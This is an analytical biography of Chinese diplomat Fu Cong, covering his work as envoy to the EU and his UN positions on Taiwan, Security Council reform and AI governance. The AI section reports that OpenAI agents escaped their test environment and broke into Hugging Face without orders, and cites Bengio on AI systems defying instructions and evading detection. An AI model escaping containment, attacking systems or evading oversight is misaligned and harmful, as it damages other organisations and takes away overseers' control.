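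The EU took five of the eight companies off the list. EU sources said the remaining three were effectively Russian, and that the five were removed because Fu had made a diplomatic commitment to press the companies to stop. On 16 June Fu denied this, saying that his government "did not commit [to] anything", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese envoy to EU denies committing to halt sanctions-busting shipments to Russia*. A European diplomat called his denial "surprising to say the least".

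Either Fu gave a private assurance that Beijing would not let him confirm, or the Europeans mistook something vaguer for a promise. He apparently made the denial in the same interview in which he said "I don't see why not". He was willing to give ground on borders, which China did not control, but not on its own exports. MERICS had wondered in January whether he could negotiate without deferring to his superiors, and after June European officials had reason to doubt that he could.

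### De-risking

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, set out the EU's policy of de-risking in a speech in March 2023. Under this policy, the EU continues to trade with China where doing so poses little risk to the economy or to national security, and cuts back where ties could expose it to coercion or let sensitive technology leak. This has meant finding other suppliers of raw materials, solar panels and batteries, controlling some technology exports, and scrutinising foreign subsidies. Decoupling would mean cutting economic ties with China much more broadly.

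Fu at first gave de-risking a qualified welcome. He told The New York Times that von der Leyen's speech read as if "two people are quarreling with each other", but that choosing de-risking over decoupling was "a positive message". In May he called it "a very vague term". In June, after the Commission urged member states to keep the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G networks, he said the ban might be a "foretaste" of what de-risking really meant. By December he was warning against making it a "synonym" for decoupling and said Europe would be tying its own hands and feet (Chen and Bai, 2023, *EU would be tying up its own hands and feet*). CSIS's *Beijing's Emerging Assessment of De-risking* describes how Chinese experts similarly cooled on the idea after a brief period of optimism, so Fu was probably following opinion in Beijing.

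The fullest public exchange took place on 14 November 2023, as reported in Euronews' *Chinese ambassador Fu Cong decries EU's assertiveness and unilateral actions* (2023). Fu called de-risking "politically motivated" and said that many of the EU's new measures were protectionist and might break World Trade Organization rules. Jorge Toledo, the EU's ambassador to China, replied by video that de-risking was "country-agnostic" and affected only a small part of trade. He added that China had pursued a more drastic policy, self-reliance, for decades.

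Toledo's point about self-reliance is good, and Fu's reported remarks do not answer it. The description of the policies as "country-agnostic" is harder to defend. They officially do not target China but address many of Europe's concerns about it, according to Chimits, Ghiretti and Stec (2023), in *EU*, and the Commission had named Huawei and ZTE. Fu was also right that the term was vague, because without a stated limit a company cannot know whether its own trade will be treated as a risk next.

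Fu argued that dependence is harmless unless somebody uses it as a weapon. He told Maçães that China relied on Europe for chip-making machines, just as Europe relied on China for other goods, and that the two could agree not to exploit this. But he had already complained to the Financial Times about Dutch curbs on exports of these machines, according to Caixin's *Beijing's EU Envoy Warns of Risks if Bloc Curbs China Trade* (2023). The EU, for its part, had gone to the World Trade Organization over Chinese restrictions on trade with Lithuania. When Chen and Bai asked Fu about reports that China had lifted the restrictions, he said only that Lithuania had created the issue. Both cases suggest that a government worried about dependence would want more than a promise not to exploit it.

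### The electric car inquiry

Von der Leyen announced an inquiry into Chinese electric cars on 13 September 2023, saying that "huge state subsidies" kept their price artificially low (Whitelaw and Nardelli, 2023, *Europe opens probe into China over cheap EVs flooding the EU*). The inquiry formally opened on 4 October. In an anti-subsidy case, the Commission estimates how much state support exporters receive and assesses whether it harms or threatens domestic producers. If it does, the Commission can impose a countervailing duty, an import charge meant to cancel out the subsidy.

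Fu made several arguments against the inquiry:

- It was procedurally incorrect, he said in November, according to Sopinska (2023), in *EU's anti-subsidy probe into Chinese EVs is procedurally flawed, envoy says*.
- Selling cars in Europe did not by itself show that China had too many factories, he told a forum the same day, as reported in Beijing Review's *China rejects EU's allegations of EV overcapacity export* (2023).
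- The EU subsidised many of its own companies, he told Bloomberg in January 2024, and if China took the same approach "there are many things that could be subject to investigation". The Jakarta Post's *China says EU's unfair EV subsidies probe risks damaging ties* (2024) carried the remarks, in which he also said that China was cooperating so that neither side would have to resort to trade measures.

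Every car exporter makes more than it sells at home, so the overcapacity argument is sound, but the case was about subsidies and the harm they did. A country can subsidise its exports without having surplus factories. European subsidies would not disprove Chinese ones either, though they would give China grounds for its own inquiry, and the remark seems to be a hint that it might open one.

Fu had been in New York for more than six months when the European Commission imposed five-year duties on electric vehicles from China on 30 October 2024 (European Commission, *EU imposes duties on unfairly subsidised electric vehicles from China*, 2024). The rates below come from EUbusiness' *EU to impose duties on electric vehicles from China*. The last column shows the resulting duty on a car with an import value of €20,000, excluding the ordinary customs duty.

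| Producer | Added duty | Cost on a €20,000 car |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (cars made in China) | 7.8% | €1,560 |
| BYD | 17.0% | €3,400 |
| Geely | 18.8% | €3,760 |
| Other companies that cooperated | 20.7% | €4,140 |
| SAIC | 35.3% | €7,060 |
| Companies that did not cooperate | 35.3% | €7,060 |

These duties make Chinese cars more expensive without shutting them out, so the case does not support Fu's warning about decoupling. Protectionism is a more plausible charge, because the duties shelter European factories. But the Commission set separate rates for individual companies and charged an American company for the cars it builds in China, as one would expect if it was measuring subsidies. It also kept talking to exporters about price undertakings, which are promises to sell above a minimum price instead of paying the duty. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson on the European Union's Adoption of Draft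 Definitive Findings*, China's Commerce Ministry still called the case "unfair, non-compliant and unreasonable", much as Fu had.

### Sanctions and the investment agreement

Fu's main proposal in Brussels was to resolve the dispute of 2021. In a December 2022 interview, he suggested "lifting the sanctions simultaneously" and urged the EU to ratify the CAI if it cared so much about access to the Chinese market. He also dismissed some of the evidence of abuses in Xinjiang as "outright lies".

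The idea implied that the two sets of sanctions were equivalent, which the EU did not accept. The EU had imposed its own over human rights. MERICS judged the swap politically unfeasible because the situation in Xinjiang did not appear to have fundamentally changed. Reinhard Bütikofer, who led the European Parliament's China delegation and was himself under Chinese sanctions, said it was still up to Beijing to act.

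By spring, EU diplomats told The New York Times, Fu had suggested in private that China could lift its sanctions first if this unblocked the agreement and brought some reciprocal step. That came much closer to the Parliament's condition that China drop its sanctions on Europeans. In public he said only that China would be "happy to explore all avenues", and in May he told Maçães that it had made "several proposals". He blamed "anti-China politicians" in Europe and the United States for the deadlock.

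Nothing seems to have come of this while he was in Brussels. When he told Chen and Bai at length what the December 2023 summit had achieved, he covered trade talks, export controls and student-style exchanges between the two societies, but mentioned neither the sanctions nor the CAI.

### Fu's reputation in Brussels

Fu was popular with the people he was trying to persuade. Most of those Maçães met in Brussels praised his "cunning intelligence", usually comparing him with blunter Chinese diplomats like Lu. MERICS found him approachable and fluent in English, but saw "no significant changes in Beijing's position" despite the new tone.

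Fu could point to some progress by the time he left in March 2024. Several European commissioners had visited Beijing, and the December summit was the first in person since 2019. He described relations as recovering and warming, though still facing "many difficulties". At his farewell party he said it was no surprise that the two sides disagreed, and asked them to handle their differences "in a friendly and collaborative way", according to *Diplomat urges China and EU to bridge gaps* (Chen, 2024). The talks he had helped to restart had resolved none of the main disputes. The car inquiry was heading towards duties, the investment agreement was still frozen, and Toledo had said in November that Europe's view of China would probably not change "any time soon".

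## Permanent Representative to the United Nations since 2024

Fu represents a government that can veto Security Council resolutions. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, but a vote against by China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States defeats it, except on procedural matters. Members also draft resolutions and negotiate the wording before a vote. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president can choose subjects for special meetings, which is how AI came onto the agenda. Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States held the second in December 2024, and South Korea planned another as the main event of its presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

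China has one vote out of 193 in the General Assembly and no veto. Most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so their weight depends largely on how many states support them, and an ambassador who introduces one needs co-sponsors.

### The letters on Japan and Taiwan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could become a "survival-threatening situation". Under Japanese law, such a situation allows the armed forces to fight even if nobody has attacked Japan. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and demanded that she retract the remark.

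Later that month Fu sent Secretary-General Guterres a letter for circulation to all UN members. In it, he said that Japanese military intervention in a war over Taiwan would be an act of aggression, and that China would exercise its right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Japan's Foreign Ministry told Reuters that the letter's claims were "entirely unacceptable", and the Japanese ambassador to the UN, Kazuyuki Yamazaki, replied with his own letter. Fu wrote again on 1 December, asking Japan to withdraw the remarks and other countries to watch for a revival of Japanese militarism. Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, called the allegations "not true at all" and said that Japan had contributed consistently to peace since the Second World War.

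The Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs against a UN member. Fu's argument therefore depends on Taiwan being part of China. If it is, a war there is a domestic matter and a foreign force that joins in is attacking China. Japan has said since 1972 that it "understands and respects" China's claim to Taiwan, which stops short of accepting it. The argument is also weaker if American forces were defending Taiwan and China attacked them first, because the United States is a UN member and Japan could say it was helping an ally under attack.

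The letters asked the Council for nothing. They put China's legal position on file in case of a war.

### Security Council reform

Between Takaichi's remark and his first letter, Fu told a General Assembly debate on reforming the Council that Japan was "totally unqualified" to ask for a permanent seat. China can block such a seat because adding one requires an amendment to the Charter, which takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

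On 22 October 2026, Fu said that Security Council reform should give more seats to developing countries, correct the "historical injustice suffered by Africa" and make special arrangements for African demands, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). The complaint is well founded, because Africa has more than a quarter of the UN's members but no permanent seat, while France, Britain and the United States hold three of the five.

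Fu was much more cautious about how to reform the Security Council. The talks cover five subjects: categories of membership, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relations with the General Assembly. He wanted states to settle all five as a package. Until they reach "a clear consensus", he said, starting text-based negotiations or setting deadlines would only deepen their differences.

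In text-based negotiations, states bargain over a single draft that shows their competing wordings side by side. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which support one another's bids for permanent seats, have wanted this for years. The intergovernmental talks began in 2009, and without a draft, delegations can restate their positions every year without compromising. In their view, consensus comes from working on a text, so it makes no sense to require it first. Fu is right that a draft unacceptable to a permanent member would fail. But requiring consensus first lets a determined minority block even the start of bargaining, much as single states have done in the Conference on Disarmament, and delay benefits China, the only Asian country with a permanent seat.

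His support for Africa also falls short of the African Union's common position, which asks for at least two permanent seats with the veto, as well as more elected ones. Fu said regional, rotating seats would be "fairer and more democratic" than adding to the two existing categories of seats. Rotating seats could give African states more time on the Council, but not the permanent seats they have asked for.

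### AI capacity-building

On 1 July 2024, eleven weeks after Fu presented his credentials, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building. Fu introduced the resolution, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. AI capacity-building means helping countries, especially developing ones, gain the skills, infrastructure and access they need to use and govern AI. In CGTN's *Ambassador Fu Cong introduces China-proposed AI resolution at UNGA* (2024), Fu said the resolution encourages practical cooperation, a stronger voice for developing countries in AI governance, a central role for the UN and "an open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment".

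China could cite that last phrase against restrictions on technology exports. The United States could accept it because the resolution was not binding. Fu said the unanimous vote demonstrated China's "leading role" in AI governance, but the Assembly had also unanimously adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, counts more than 120 co-sponsors for the American resolution, in which the Assembly asked states to protect human rights at every stage from an AI system's design to its use.

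China followed up with the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of states that it leads with Zambia. Fu (2026) said in May, in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, that the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, bringing together nearly 200 representatives. Another workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was to follow in Zhejiang province with the UN's economic and social department. According to Fudan University, more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended the May meeting.

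Two hundred people is about one for each UN member state. Workshops can teach officials how to buy or regulate AI, but they do not provide computing power, which is what many poor countries lack most. Mills cites an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel on AI's estimate that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. In May Fu warned against AI becoming a game for "the rich countries and the wealthy", but on these figures China is one of the two countries best placed to prevent that.

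Most governments share Fu's emphasis on capacity-building. Tanner and colleagues note that when the UN held consultations before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The other groups included companies, academics and civil society, and most of them put safety first.

### Free choice, blocs and human control

On 23 September 2026, Fu spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security that France had called. It was the first Council meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

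According to Xinhua, Fu said in the speech that AI is now part of global supply chains, so every state has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the market. He said exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides slow progress and harm smaller states. They also split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, which he called a serious hidden danger to global security. On military AI, he asked states to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and to ensure that humans always keep the final decision. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance, with more say for developing countries. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also warned major powers against pursuing "digital hegemony".

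He repeated much of this on 24 November, when he told the Council to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers, and inciting bloc confrontation", Xinhua reported. The argument is national policy. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as the guide at the Council's AI meeting a year earlier, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

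Blocs plausibly make AI less safe, because countries that use incompatible systems and don't trust one another will find it harder to share warnings about a dangerous fault. At the September meeting, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also gave the Council an example that supports free choice. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face. Delangue said the company had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). However, lighter restrictions could also help an attacker, so the example supports having a choice of suppliers more than it supports light restrictions.

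In October 2024 Fu had gone further, telling the Council that man-made divisions would harm peace more than the risks of the technology itself (Fu 2024, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). He gave no evidence for this claim, and it is harder to defend after an incident in which a single American company's agents attacked another company without anyone ordering it.

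The demand for a final human decision does not specify what the human must decide. A commander might approve each target, or might only launch the weapon and keep the power to call it off. China's 2022 definition of acceptable autonomous weapons would allow the second arrangement. Fu's 2024 statement that "machines' autonomous killing must be prevented" seems to rule out more than that definition does.

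### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, mainly to slow Chinese military development. Fu did not name these controls in his October 2024 speech, but he was almost certainly referring to them. He accused "individual countries" of using national security to "strangle other countries' high-tech businesses" and of building a "small yard and high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for tight controls on a few technologies. He said the small yard had become a large one with an Iron Curtain around it.

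The controls are barriers in Fu's sense, since they single out a country and override the market, but that does not make them illegitimate. A right to choose among the products on offer does not oblige anyone to sell, and the same chip can train a medical or a military model. Fu also accepts the principle behind export controls. In the same speech he supported peaceful uses of technology "while advancing non-proliferation goals", and the department he used to run in Beijing deals with China's own export controls.

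So his objection must be that Washington has drawn the line in the wrong place, and he has not said where it should be. Two possible tests are whether a control covers only equipment that makes a real military difference, and whether it spares countries that pose no threat. A rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 would have failed the second test, because it capped chip exports to most of the world, including many developing countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Fu's case against American controls is strongest against measures like this one and weakest against limits on chips for a military rival.

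His description of exclusive circles also seems to fit Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories by June 2026, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama. China is outside it. But these governments joined, and a state's right to choose its own technology presumably includes the right to choose American partners. Washington also appeals to sovereignty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "sovereign AI technologies" as the alternative to global governance.

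### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding convention in Shanghai in July 2026. On 31 July, Fu described it to diplomats in New York as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. China Daily paraphrased him as saying it would "complement and reinforce" the UN through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications. "We see the UN as the main channel", he said.

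Some developing countries welcomed it. Moses Jeres, of Zambia's UN mission, said a lack of computing power was the main obstacle for most African countries, so the promises made in Shanghai about access to it were "of real consequence". Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said developing countries needed the data, models and computing capacity to build their own AI, not just finished products. Gill called the conference in Shanghai "a significant step forward" for capacity-building, but added that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

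Outside observers are warier. Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution in Washington, see Chinese "ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure". Mills calls WAICO a rival bloc that is drawing in poorer countries faster than UN bodies can reach them. But Mills also gives the best reason for having it. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in the major international AI initiatives. Countries excluded from all of these initiatives lose little by joining WAICO.

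WAICO could help the UN or compete with it, depending on what it does. Training engineers and sharing computing power would add to the UN's efforts, which include a network of training centres that the UN promoted in July 2026 with Chinese support. But if 29 countries adopted Chinese technical rules through WAICO before the other 164 had agreed on any, the organisation would help to cause the split that Fu warned of in September. This is possible, because Jeres mentioned undertakings on "AI standards frameworks" as well as computing. WAICO is open to every state, as Fu stressed, but it could still become a bloc if China's rivals stay away.

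In October Fu said that the intergovernmental talks were "the only legitimate platform" for discussing Security Council reform and that China "firmly opposes any attempt to launch an alternative platform". China itself launched a new forum for AI, however, where it had more to gain from one.

### The American refusal

The United States objects to the role that Fu wants the UN to have in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI, according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios warned the Council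 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

This does not rule out all cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation, at New York University, reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. That deal somewhat weakens Fu's claim for the UN, because the two leading AI powers reached it between themselves.

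Fu answered the American position mainly by appealing to fairness, arguing that AI is "a shared asset for all humanity" and so a few countries should not write its rules. China Daily (2024) reported that he had made a similar argument to the Council in December 2024, when he opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued more directly from the Council's role, saying that any technology that affects warfare and sovereignty is its business and that it should not wait for a disaster. He also warned against too much regulation.

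Fu isn't asking for strict rules either. Asked about regulation in July, he said that too much would "stifle innovation", but that giving companies free rein would expose societies to danger. Trump could agree with the first point, but *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's position.

Critics doubt that the UN can govern AI. The Stimson Center, another Washington research institute, wrote after the 2025 debate that the UN was trying to govern fast-moving threats with procedures from "an era of telegrams". Including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything substantial, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next Global Dialogue is not until May 2027, and China gives up little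 by supporting a process this slow. China can also veto any Security Council resolution on AI, as can the United States, so binding rules from the Council would need the consent of both.

### The risks he names

Most of the dangers Fu describes in his speeches come from people misusing AI. In 2024 he listed terrorist recruitment, deepfakes, cyberattacks and espionage, and blamed AI-driven algorithms for civilian casualties in Gaza and Lebanon. In September 2026 he again warned about terrorists and criminal gangs, an arms race and a widening gap between rich and poor countries.

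The other speakers that day were more worried about the systems themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said that some AI systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Fu referred to AI's "endogenous" risks, those arising within the technology, and asked for emergency response and cooperation across borders. In 2024 he had said that AI must stay "under human control at all times". But he has treated control as a principle for states to uphold, and has said little about how an AI system might escape it or how anyone would check that it had not.

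Fu's October 2024 and May 2026 speeches do not mention human rights or governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens. Xinhua's report of his September speech does not mention biological weapons. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that all countries agree not to use AI to develop such weapons. Fu spent much of his earlier career discussing narrow bans of this kind.
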